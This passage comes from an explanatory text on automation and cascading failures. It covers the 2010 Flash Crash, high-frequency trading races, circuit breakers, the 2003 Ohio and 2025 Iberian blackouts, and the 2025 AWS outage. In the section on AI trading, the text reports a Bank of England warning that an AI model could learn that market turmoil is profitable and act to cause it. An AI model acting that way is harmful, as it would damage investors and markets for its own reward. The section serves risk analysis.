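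A different explanation appeared in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his house near Heathrow Airport. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. His software kept four to six very large sell orders in the market at once, according to the CFTC's complaint as quoted in City A.M.'s *British trader Navinder Singh Sarao arrested and charged over 2010 “flash crash”*. On 6 May his orders made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini, according to a passage of the complaint that Themis Trading reproduced.

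The CFTC (2015) alleged only that Sarao had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). He spent four months in jail after his arrest, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after hearing of his "extraordinary cooperation" against other market cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

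An admission in a settlement is weak evidence about what caused a crash, because the defendant has other reasons to sign. The timing also helps Sarao's case, since his large orders ran from 12:17 to 2:40 pm New York time and ended just before the steepest fall began, about five minutes before the low. Fortune (2016) reported that Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the day's trading at the level of milliseconds and thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing could have caused the crash. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed the state of the market combined with a large and badly executed sell order. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* pointed out that Sarao's conduct that day was habitual. His spoofing therefore can't by itself explain why the market crashed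 on that particular day, though it may have helped to frighten off buyers.

The joint report's explanation has held up best. The sell program was the largest single source of selling pressure, and it did so much damage because the market was thin and full of programs that quickly resold what they bought. Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The crash is close to what Perrow means by interactive complexity, because the fund company could not see how other firms' programs would treat its contracts, and those firms did not know how much it still had to sell.

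### Why traders cannot simply slow down

If everyone traded more slowly, people would have more time to step in. But a firm that slows down alone loses money. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why.

Suppose three firms trade one company's shares. One of them offers to buy a share for one cent less than it is worth and to sell a share for one cent more. Ninety investors a day each trade one share with it, so it collects 90 cents. Ten times a day, news that all three firms see at the same instant changes the share's value by ten cents. The first firm tries to withdraw its old price, and the other two try to trade at that price before it can, which would gain the winner nine cents. Traders call this sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even when all three are equally fast, and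 each wins a third of the races.

The firm that posts prices loses nine cents in two-thirds of the ten races, or 60 cents a day, which leaves it 30 of the 90 cents it collects. The other two firms each win a third of the races and also make 30 cents. If fast equipment costs each firm 20 cents a day, each keeps 10. A firm that gave up its equipment alone would lose every race. If it was posting prices, it would lose all 90 cents it collected, and if it was sniping, it would win nothing. All three would be better off giving up the equipment together, because each would still win a third of the races and would keep the full 30 cents. But any one of them could then buy the equipment back, win every race and keep 70 cents.

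This is the same game the two firms played, except that firms compete by getting faster instead of by dropping review. Investors pay for the race, because the quoting firm has to charge them enough to cover what the snipers take. The race also has no natural stopping point, since a firm only needs to be slightly faster than its rivals to win.

Nobody knew how common such races were until Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted them in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers used the legal powers of Britain's financial regulator to get every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These included failed attempts to trade at an old price and failed attempts to cancel an order at that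 price.

| What Aquilina and colleagues measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | about 22% |
| Average value of winning a race | about £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Cost to trades outside races | 0.53 hundredths of a percent |

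The last figure is about 53 pence on a trade of £10,000. The researchers calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide total is much less certain than the London measurements, because the researchers had to assume that other exchanges resemble London. Budish is a leading advocate of the reform that these numbers support. But the method is simple, and the winner lost money in about one race in five, so the researchers were not just selecting profitable trades.

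A safety check that took ten microseconds (millionths of a second) would make a firm lose a typical race. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to anything, at least 20,000 times as long, so firms can't have a person approve these trades. Even automatic checks can make a firm lose races to rivals that skip them. A legal requirement such as the market access rule helps because it applies to rivals too, although firms still have a reason to make their checks as fast as they can.

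### What investors gained

Automation has also saved investors a great deal of money by lowering the cost of trading, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades. A program can now update thousands of prices without a dealer having to be paid to do it, and competition among such programs narrows the gap between buying and selling prices. Going back to human dealers would bring back much of the earlier cost.

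But the fall in trading costs is a better argument for automation than for the race to trade faster. Most of that fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Algorithmic trading grew from 30% of American share volume in 2005 to about 70% in 2009, according to a research firm's estimates cited by the Chicago Fed (2010). Since then, firms have gone from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths. An investor saving for retirement probably gains little from trades that are a few microseconds faster.

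### Batch auctions, speed bumps and price limits

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and fill them together at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. In the published version of their paper (2015), they suggest an auction every tenth of a second. A firm ten microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit from that speed only if news arrived in the last ten microseconds of an interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise, firms that wanted to trade at an outdated price would be in the same auction and have to outbid each other.

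The three economists also expect batch auctions to make small flash crashes less likely, because firms that no longer fear sniping would offer to trade more shares. Batch auctions probably would not have been enough to prevent the crash on 6 May, because the sell program would have gone through 7,800 auctions in its first 13 minutes, still selling 9% of volume. They would remove much of the reward for speed, so firms could use slower checks, but a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for a human supervisor to intervene. Most large exchanges still trade continuously, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

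A speed bump delays orders by a fixed amount. The American exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. Delaying everything equally leaves the order of arrival unchanged, so a speed bump can stop sniping only if it exempts something. Some exchanges have proposed to delay the orders that snipe but not the cancellations. IEX instead updates the prices of certain orders itself, without the delay. Several exchanges in the United States and Britain proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, and Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about whether to require or even allow them. Like batch auctions, speed bumps are meant to stop sniping and don't protect against a program that sells too fast.

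Regulators have gone much further with price limits and circuit breakers. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges began a trial that halted trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes. A permanent system of price bands for individual shares later replaced the trial. Other circuit breakers halt the whole American stock market, and they stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices kept falling on some of those days, as one would expect when there is real bad news.

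Other trading halts have had worse results. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than a thousand times. Many of the halts were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders could not tell what those funds were worth while some of the shares were also halted. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the circuit breaker. Investors who expected a closure had a reason to sell before they were locked in, and the two limits were so close together that they could treat the pause as a warning that the market was about to close.

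The CME's pause avoided this problem because it was hard to see coming and lasted only five seconds, so nobody had to fear being trapped. Short pauses suit crashes caused by programs reacting to each other, but they can do little to stop a fall when investors have good reason to sell. They also have to cover related markets together, as the CME urged after the Flash Crash.

### AI systems that react alike

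The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules that people had written. Trading firms now also use AI models that learn from data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. This could happen if firms rely on the same few models or train their own on the same data. The committee also said a model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anybody intending this.

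These are warnings about what could happen, and the Flash Crash is only partly a precedent for them. The programs involved in 2010 behaved quite differently from one another. One sold to hedge, some resold within seconds, some spread the fall from futures to shares, and some switched themselves off. Programs evidently do not need to be similar to cause a crash, but similar models could make recovery harder. The five-second pause helped because there were traders who wanted to buy when it ended. A pause would help much less if every model used it to reach the same decision to sell.

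## Power blackouts: how one failed line takes down a grid

Power grids relied on automatic circuit breakers long before stock exchanges did. A device called a relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. If the readings suggest a fault, the relay opens a switch that disconnects, or "trips", the line to protect it from damage. The power it was carrying then shifts almost instantly to other lines, much as sell orders in the Flash Crash fell on fewer and fewer buyers while trading firms paused.

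### How much spare capacity a grid needs

Suppose five identical lines carry power into a city and share the load equally. Each can carry 100 units. If each carries 79, the total is 395, and when one line fails the other four carry 98.75 each, so the city keeps its power. If each carries 81, the total is 405, and losing one line puts 101.25 on each of the others, which is more than they can carry, so they fail too. Before the first failure, the two grids look almost the same, and neither has an overloaded line.

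More generally, suppose n lines each carry a load L and have a capacity C. After one fails, each of the others carries nL/(n−1). This must not exceed C, so L/C can be at most (n−1)/n, which is 50% for two lines, 80% for five and 95% for twenty. To survive two failures at once, five lines could each carry at most 60% of their capacity. On an ordinary day, the unused capacity seems like wasted money.

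A failure much like the five-line example happened in Ontario on 9 November 1965. Five lines carried power north from a generating plant towards Toronto. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a relay tripped one of them because its load had passed 375 megawatts (MW), and the operators did not know the relay was set to trip at that level. The other four tripped within 2.5 seconds. The power swings that followed blacked out much of the northeastern United States and affected 30 million people.

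Even the grid at 79 is safe only until its first failure. Its four remaining lines then carry 98.75 each, above the four-line limit of 75. Operators have to reduce the load or reroute power before anything else fails, and North American rules in 2003 required them to do so within 30 minutes. They often have some time because a real line with a small overload heats up and sags before it fails.

Another way to model a cascade is to count failures instead of loads. If each failure causes R more on average, the first causes R, those cause R², and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R). That is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until there is little grid left. Using up a bit more spare capacity raises R, which may do little harm when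 R is low but a great deal when it is already close to 1.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If follow-on failures occur independently, more than a third of first failures at R = 0.99 cause no others, and a few huge cascades account for most of the average. Operators who have seen many failures end harmlessly have only weak evidence that the next one will. The task force noted that very large North American outages were more frequent than a bell curve would predict.

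### Models of cascades in networks

Both calculations treat every line as alike, but other models account for how the parts of a network are connected. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes one that Duncan Watts introduced in 2002, in which each point in a network fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is one-fifth, a single failure can spread across the whole network only when points have between one and five neighbours on average. With fewer links, the network is too disconnected for the failure to spread far, and with more, one failed neighbour is too small a share to make a typical point fail. Adding links can therefore help failures spread or help contain them, depending on how many links there are already.

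In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai modelled overloads by assuming that each point can carry only a fixed percentage more than its normal load, since capacity costs money. (In the five-line example, that percentage has to be at least 25.) They found that disabling one heavily loaded point can bring down much of an uneven network, while losing a lightly loaded one usually changes little. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same model to links and describes a cascade that jumped to distant parts of the network, even though every link could carry 50% more than its normal load. An operator who watches only the area around the first failure could miss it.

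*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by Buldyrev and co-authors, studies networks that depend on each other, as a power grid and its control computers may. A failure in one network causes failures in the other, which cause more in the first. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network breaks down gradually as random failures accumulate, while interdependent networks can collapse abruptly. A few points with very many links help a single network survive random failures but make interdependent networks more vulnerable to them.

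These models are too simple to predict what a particular grid will do. Motter and Lai's, for example, sends everything along the shortest path, whereas electricity divides among all available paths. The models also leave out voltage, badly set relays and the people in the control room, all of which mattered in 2003.

### Ohio, 2003: an afternoon without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

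FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm when equipment failed or passed a limit. Shortly after 2:14 pm, the software stalled while processing an alarm. Nothing was set up to warn anyone that the alarms had stopped, so the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. Bainbridge had pointed out twenty years earlier that someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

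At 2:41 the server running the alarms failed. The system automatically moved the stalled software to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the control room whether they were working. Accurate data about the grid kept arriving, but an operator would have had to search many separate screens to find the important changes.

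At 3:05 a major line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 3:32 and a third at 3:41. Each failure shifted load onto the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag, but all three lines were within their emergency limits and would not have tripped from overload alone. The task force blamed trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Planning for one failure at a time gives little protection when several lines share the same weakness.

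The task force's modelling indicates that the grid could have survived any single failure until 3:05, but not after that, even though no line was overloaded. FirstEnergy had a program that could have revealed this, but nobody used it that afternoon. The regional coordinator, MISO, was also supposed to watch for such problems. One of its analysts had switched off the automatic runs of a monitoring program while fixing an error, then forgotten to switch them back on and gone to lunch. Missing information about another failed line later kept the program from working until about 3:40.

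Several people outside the control room noticed problems. A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not follow up. From 3:35 power plant staff were calling about strange voltages. Operators rarely passed these clues on to each other, and some sat across the hall from the rest. At 3:42 one operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

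The staff then discussed restarting the whole computer system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious by the time they understood the fault, and a restart would have left the operators with even less information for a while. They restarted the system the next morning, which fixed the alarms.

Smaller lines had begun to fail at 3:39 under the load shifted from the larger ones. At 4:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, tripped because its current was so high and its voltage so low that its relay responded as if there were a short circuit, though the line had not touched a tree. Relays on many other lines did the same, which pushed power onto still more lines. By 4:13, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, most of them in the last few minutes.

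The task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has begun. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis–Star. Operators elsewhere had a few minutes at most, and many of them did not know about the problems in Ohio.

Québec escaped the blackout almost entirely. It exchanges power with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass on sudden disturbances much less readily than ordinary lines do. This looser coupling also means that Québec gets less support from its neighbours, because the links cannot provide instant help when a power station fails.

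### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the others. In the five-line example, after one line fails, the remaining four have to carry 405 units but can carry only 400. Cutting off 5 units, a little over 1% of the load, keeps the other 400 supplied if someone does it before those lines fail too. Motter's *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* proposes a similar approach for networks in general, in which removing selected parts right after the first failure keeps the cascade smaller.

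The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of the power FirstEnergy was supplying in Ohio. The blackout interrupted 61,800 MW, about 41 times the amount that needed to be shed. That amount had grown quickly as lines failed. The task force also modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before 3:41. It doubted that these would have kept the third line from touching the tree beneath it, but concluded that shedding load then would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

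These figures come from simulations, and they do not show that FirstEnergy could have made the cuts in time. Its operators had the authority to shed load, and a duty to do so in an emergency. But the company had no automatic load-shedding scheme in the area and few switches that the control room could operate remotely. Its plan relied mostly on sending people out to do the switching. An operator who fully understood the situation at 3:45 might still have struggled to cut off 1,500 MW in 20 minutes.

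Shedding load also takes some courage, because even when it works, the customers who lost power are angry and nobody sees the blackout it prevented. The task force found that operators had been reluctant to shed load in earlier disturbances, and recommended protecting those who follow approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. That would give operators some of the security that sailors have when they suspend flight operations on an aircraft carrier.

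Operators have sometimes limited a blackout by cutting off some customers in time. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the cascade that followed affected 2 million people across the American West. A similar disturbance began the next day, but it spread no further after an operator cut off customers by hand as the voltage around Boise began to collapse. In 2003, New England's grid separated from its neighbours and mostly survived. Its operators then cut off about 500 MW of demand by hand to stop the voltage from collapsing.

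When a failure spreads faster, only an automatic scheme can shed load in time. In August 1996, a blackout in the West interrupted 28,000 MW while one such scheme was out of service. The task force estimated that the loss would have been less than 7,200 MW if the scheme had been in service.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too much voltage

On 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding operated as planned in Spain and Portugal but did not prevent a total blackout on the mainland of both countries. The voltage in Spain was too high, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. High voltage had never caused a blackout in Europe before, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

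Generators and other equipment control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power lines also produce it, and when they carry little power they produce more than they use up, so the voltage rises. Generators disconnect automatically if the voltage gets high enough to damage them. But when a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for those still connected.

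| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces, including Segovia and Seville |
| 12:33:19 | The grid's frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

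The first three events removed about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. Load shedding then cut off customers to balance the lost generation. This is the right response to a shortage of power, and it might have prevented the Ohio blackout. It was no use in Spain because it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, as Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which generators could disconnect en masse. Many generators also had protection settings that did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid.

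At 12:32, Spain was using only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators had earlier calmed power swings across the grid with measures agreed between France and Spain, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings, only minutes before they needed them again, according to Power Magazine. Staff had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out by hand, and they ran out of time. Nobody can be sure that the unused 42% would have been enough.

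Spain's operators had only seconds to intervene once the generators began to disconnect, but unusual voltage changes had started two hours earlier, at about 10:30. pv magazine reports that the operators could see the voltage but could not see in real time how far generators were falling short of the reactive power the grid needed. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour in which better information could have helped them prevent the blackout. In Spain, better information would have helped mainly by prompting someone to prepare before 12:32, because by then only an automatic response was fast enough.

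Much of that response was already technically possible. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Spain had for years required them to be able to control voltage but had not used the capability, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. The grid operator was due to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

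### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start alone. This is called a black start. They connect some customers to each of these stations to form small islands, then carefully join the islands together. People have to direct this work. They also had to direct the recovery of Amazon's cloud six months later, when its automation failed to repair itself.

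Hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco helped operators restore power after the Iberian blackout, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Portugal had its grid back at 12:22 am and Spain at 4:00 am, after almost 16 hours. Hydroelectric plants also helped in 2003, when stations at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence kept the power on in part of western New York. Operators used that area to restore power to the rest of the state and Ontario.

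The surviving connections matter because a grid without them must rely on a manual fallback that people almost never use. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, has since warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Digital Substation argues for compulsory black-start tests at least every three years. Testing individual stations would be far easier than rehearsing the whole process, which might mean deliberately cutting off customers.

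### Who was responsible

The European panel found no single cause and did not assign liability. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel, but its members included one representative of Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and three from the CNMC, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. When the first findings came out, Modern Power Systems reported that the panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies.

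Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its defence systems had worked as planned and could not have contained an incident of this kind. The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Their association's president, Marina Serrano, said the company had failed to act on repeated earlier warnings about voltage and had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning machines such as those in nuclear, gas and hydroelectric plants (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

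The CNMC has opened cases against both sides. In June 2026, possible fines of €558 million were pending (Economía Digital, *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire*, 2026). By December the regulator had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements. Only three cases were classed as "very serious", including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company and one against the utility Iberdrola (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). The oil company Repsol is suing Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for €120 million, though it also holds Red Eléctrica responsible (Irigoyen, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*, 2026).

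The panel found that some conventional generators did not provide the required voltage control and that Red Eléctrica depended on manual switching. The blackout also raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, although the government and some experts reject that link, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). Wind and solar plants did contribute by disconnecting and by not responding to the voltage. But they did not respond because of the way Spain had chosen to operate them, so this is a poor argument against renewable energy in general.

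### Whether competition uses up spare capacity

In the 1990s, North American governments began opening electricity markets to competition. The task force lists changes that came with this, all of which fit the two-firm game. Utilities had become less willing to spend money on reliability that brought in no revenue, and they ran their lines closer to their limits. North America had started no major transmission projects in 10 to 15 years, while demand kept growing.

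But the list does not measure how much of the change was due to competition, and the 2003 blackout is a poor example of competition's effects. When the first line hit a tree, FirstEnergy's grid still had enough spare capacity to survive one failure. The company cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry, and no national standard covered tree clearing. The 1965 blackout happened long before these markets opened. The task force did not name competition among the direct causes. It thought reliability and competition could be compatible if regulators protected both, and it recommended an independent study of how they affect each other.

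A utility can have too little reason to pay for reliability even if it has no competitors. At least four-fifths of the load lost in 2003 was outside FirstEnergy's Ohio system, so most of the benefit of better tree-trimming or more spare capacity would have gone to other companies' customers. The reliability standards that should have corrected this were voluntary, and the industry reliability council that wrote them could not fine anyone for ignoring them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties, and Congress passed a law to do so in 2005.

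Spain had a similar gap twenty years later. Its rules required conventional generators to provide a specified amount of reactive power at least 75% of the time, but ENTSO-E found that they faced no economic consequence for falling short. A company that improved its voltage control would have paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with every competitor on the grid.

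## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: automation that could not repair itself

Thousands of organisations depend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, storage and databases from data centres around the world. Late on 19 October 2025, AWS's largest region, in northern Virginia, began to fail, and engineers needed more than 14 hours to restore normal service. They knew within minutes that something was wrong and had the authority to intervene, but the automation could not repair its own fault, and several of the engineers' tools had also failed.

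Signal, the messaging app, stopped working. British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website, and some internet-connected mattresses became useless, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

### A blank entry in the internet's phone book

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses (Jacobson, 2025, *What is DNS?*). Many AWS services store data in DynamoDB, a database service, and a program that needs DynamoDB first looks up its address in DNS. That night, the DNS entry for DynamoDB in Virginia went blank. The database was still running, but programs could not open new connections to it.

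The DNS entry changes often because DynamoDB spreads its traffic over hundreds of machines in each region, and Amazon keeps adding and replacing them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that keep the entry up to date. A planner writes plans that list the addresses to use and how much traffic each should get. An enactor puts the newest plan into DNS. Three copies of the enactor run independently in separate places so that updates continue if one fails.

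Craig Howard, an AWS engineer who works on DynamoDB, explained the fault in a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Suppose one copy of the enactor starts to apply plan 110, after checking that it is newer than the plan in use. The copies take turns making changes, and this one misses its turn several times. Meanwhile the planner keeps writing plans. Another copy applies plan 145 and starts a clean-up, which deletes very old plans. Just then the delayed copy gets its turn. It does not repeat its check, so it replaces plan 145 with plan 110. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is old, and the entry now points to nothing. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first.

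The next plan should have filled the blank, but each update also had to save the plan in use so that engineers could go back to it if the new one was bad. The code could not handle having no plan to save, and because an update took effect either completely or not at all, every new plan failed. Running three copies of the enactor protects against a broken machine, but not against a fault in the code they share.

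Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on the blog Surfing Complexity (2025), counts five safeguards that combined to cause the outage: the three copies, the turn-taking, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved plan. Each seems sensible by itself, but their combination is a clear example of Perrow's argument that every safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. Engineers later checked the system with a mathematical model and found that the original design was sound. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the fault, much as moving a counter had at Knight.

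### Fifty minutes to find the fault

Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who joined the emergency call while off duty, describes the night in Gergely's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025). By coincidence, part of the region's network began losing data at 11:48 pm, seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts. Six minutes later, an automated diagnosis suggested that the network was to blame. This was a reasonable guess, since a network fault can disrupt everything that relies on the network, so the team began fixing the network. At 12:26 am, a message in the incident chat alerted them to a bigger problem with DynamoDB. They looked up its address with a standard tool and saw that the DNS records were faulty. AWS says the DNS fault was diagnosed at 12:38.

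DynamoDB's team took 15 minutes to find the one alarm, out of hundreds, that pointed directly at the cause. Howard warned that teams often respond to an outage by adding another alarm, which makes the next large outage harder to diagnose. Having far too many alarms delayed AWS's engineers, just as having no working alarms had delayed the operators in Ohio in 2003.

### Repairing the entry by hand

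After finding the cause, the engineers still needed a way to fix it. They had practised for stalled updates, but many of their repair tools worked through the enactor, which had broken. The records had long random labels that a program could handle easily but a tired person would struggle to tell apart. The team had also never needed to overwrite these records by hand, or to learn how, because the automation had always done it reliably. This differs from the problem Bainbridge worried about, in which operators lose skills they once had.

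Amazon did have people who knew the system well. By 12:50 engineers who had designed the enactor were on the call, and the seven DynamoDB engineers on it had worked at Amazon for a combined 50 years or more. Some journalists blamed the outage on the departure of experienced staff. Gergely rejects this because so many of the builders were still there to help. A company whose builders had left would probably have taken longer to recover.

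The engineers first forced the correct addresses into one of Amazon's internal networks, which restored sign-in services and some of their own tools by 1:15. For the full repair, they stopped the automation so that it could not interfere, then replaced the broken entry with one that pointed to a stored plan. The records were correct again by 2:25, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded saved blank answers.

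Amazon could do without this automation for a while because DNS keeps its last entries when nothing updates them. While it was off, Amazon could not easily add capacity, but it did not urgently need to. The same race could have happened in any region, so by 5:38 am engineers had switched off the planner and enactors worldwide. They had fixed the fault and switched everything back on by 28 October.

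### Congestive collapse

When DynamoDB came back, a second failure began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A manager program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since 11:48 pm. Virtual computers already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. At 2:25 am the manager began trying to renew the expired leases, but it soon stopped making progress.

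AWS calls this state congestive collapse. A system falls so far behind that its work expires before it is finished, so it stays busy and achieves nothing. In a hypothetical example, a manager processes 100 lease requests a minute from servers, in order of arrival. Each request expires after five minutes and the server sends a new one, but the manager still processes the old one. If 2,000 servers send requests at once, 500 get leases in the first five minutes. The other 1,500 requests expire, and 1,500 new ones join the queue behind them. The manager needs 15 minutes to work through the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too. Every five minutes it clears 500 requests while another 1,500 arrive, so it never grants another lease.

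A small increase in the backlog can stop the manager from recovering. If 900 servers request leases at once, it catches up by itself in 17 minutes, but if more than 1,000 do, it never catches up without help, even after the cause of the backlog is gone. An engineer can fix this by restarting the manager to empty the queue, then admitting only 400 requests every five minutes. The manager finishes each batch in four minutes, so the remaining 1,500 servers all have leases within 20 minutes.

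AWS's engineers ended up doing much the same. They had "no established operational recovery procedure" and worked carefully to avoid making things worse. After several other attempts, at 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, calls restarting the most time-honoured repair for everything from household appliances to worldwide computer systems.

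### Switching off automatic failover

The delay had also created a backlog of network settings, so new virtual computers started without working connections. Because the settings arrived late, health checks by the service that spreads traffic across customers' computers alternated between failing and passing. The service removed equipment after each failure and put it back after each pass. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered automatic failover, which steers traffic away from a site that appears to have failed, so healthy equipment went out of use. Relays in Ohio had similarly added to the 2003 blackout by disconnecting lines that had no short circuit.

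Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm. Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) cites the ability to switch off failover as an example of the manual controls engineers need for unforeseen failures. Engineers also need enough expertise to know when to use them.

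The table divides the outage into stages, using the times that AWS gives.

| Stage | Pacific time | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the DNS fault | 11:48 pm to 12:38 am | 50 min |
| Restoring the DNS records | 12:38 to 2:25 am | 1 h 47 min |
| Renewing the server leases | 2:25 to 5:28 am | 3 h 3 min |
| Clearing the backlog of network settings | 5:28 to 10:36 am | 5 h 8 min |
| Removing the limits on new work | 10:36 am to 1:50 pm | 3 h 14 min |
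| Restoring most remaining services | 1:50 to 2:20 pm | 30 min |

The original fault accounts for less than a fifth of this time. Engineers spent most of the rest clearing backlogs, which they had to do gradually to avoid another collapse. A faster diagnosis might have shortened the whole outage by much more than it shortened the first stage, because fewer leases would have expired. Some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until 4:05 the next morning.

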